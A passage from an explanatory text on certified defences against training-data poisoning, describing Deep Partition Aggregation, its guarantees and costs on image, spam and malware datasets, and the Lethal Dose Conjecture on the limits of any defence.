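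The argument holds whatever the poisoned images look like and however the attacker made them. The defender therefore doesn't have to guess the attack, and an attacker within the limit gains nothing by adapting to the defense. The argument also requires no assumption about where the clean data come from, unlike the 2017 certificate, which bounds the average loss under a fixed filter.

The defender must follow two rules. First, the part an image goes into must depend only on the image. Levine and Feizi add up its pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k, the number of parts. If they assigned images in order, one extra image at the start could move all the later ones into different parts. Second, training must be repeatable, so that a part without poison always yields the same model. To ensure this, they sort the images and fix the random seeds.

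### What the guarantee costs

The largest possible guarantee is k/2, when all the models agree. Using more parts raises this maximum but leaves each model with less data, so the models make more mistakes and the votes become closer. The table's last column gives the number of additions or deletions at which half of the test images are still guaranteed a correct answer.

| Data | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
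|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

On MNIST, the guarantee covers 448 poisoned images, or 0.75% of the training data, which is a useful level of protection. On CIFAR-10, it covers nine poisoned photos in a training set of 50,000, and accuracy is 70%, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network trained on all the data. An attacker able to add poison equal to 3% of that training set could add 1,500 photos.

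These numbers are pessimistic for indiscriminate attacks, because Levine and Feizi assume that the attacker can use the full allowance on each test image separately. An attacker who wants to cause many errors must do so with one set of poisoned images, which may be much harder.

The guarantee is far stronger against label flipping, a weak form of poisoning in which the attacker can only change labels. Each model can then learn features from all the images without their labels, and only the labels have to be split into separate parts. With 1,000 parts, this version tolerated 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 at 89% accuracy.

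For the spam filter, DPA would need to split the training data into at least 249 parts to guarantee any prediction against 124 poisoned emails, even if its models voted unanimously. Each model would have to learn from about 17 emails, each described by 5,116 word counts.

A defender can also use DPA with fewer parts and hope that it protects against more poisoned files than the theorem guarantees. This helped little against the malware attack Bi-Iocane. The test used five parts, which could guarantee an answer against at most two poisoned files, while the attacker used 100 per target. A guarantee against 100 would take 201 parts of about 1,200 files each, and it is an open question whether malware detectors trained on so few files would be accurate enough.

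### How much poison any defence can tolerate

It may be impossible to do much better than DPA. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) suggest that if the best possible learner needs m clean examples to classify a test input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than N/m poisoned examples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor.

A simple case shows why the two quantities might be linked. Suppose the inputs fall into ten perfectly separate groups of equal size, and the learner only has to learn each group's label. To learn one group's label, it needs an example from that group, which takes about ten random examples. An attacker who wants to hide that label has to corrupt only that group, or about a tenth of the data. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for this case, for a task in which the learner can only memorise unrelated inputs, and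 for classes that follow bell curves of the same shape, but it remains unproven for real data.

If the conjecture is true, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. DPA trains N/m models on parts of m examples each. Most of the models are right, and overturning their majority takes a number of poisoned examples proportional to N/m. A stronger defence would then need models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training DPA's models on more varied distortions of each image. On CIFAR-10, the models reached the same accuracy with half as many photos, so the defender could use twice as many parts. The number of poisoned photos that DPA tolerated roughly doubled, from nine to about 18, which is still a small fraction of the 50,000 in the dataset. On GTSRB, the number tolerated more than tripled.

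Suya and colleagues point out that the conjecture can overstate the power of an attacker who can only insert examples and wants to raise the overall error, because it assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can delete examples as well as insert them. The conjecture is also hard to apply in practice, because the number of clean examples the best possible learner would need is usually unknown.
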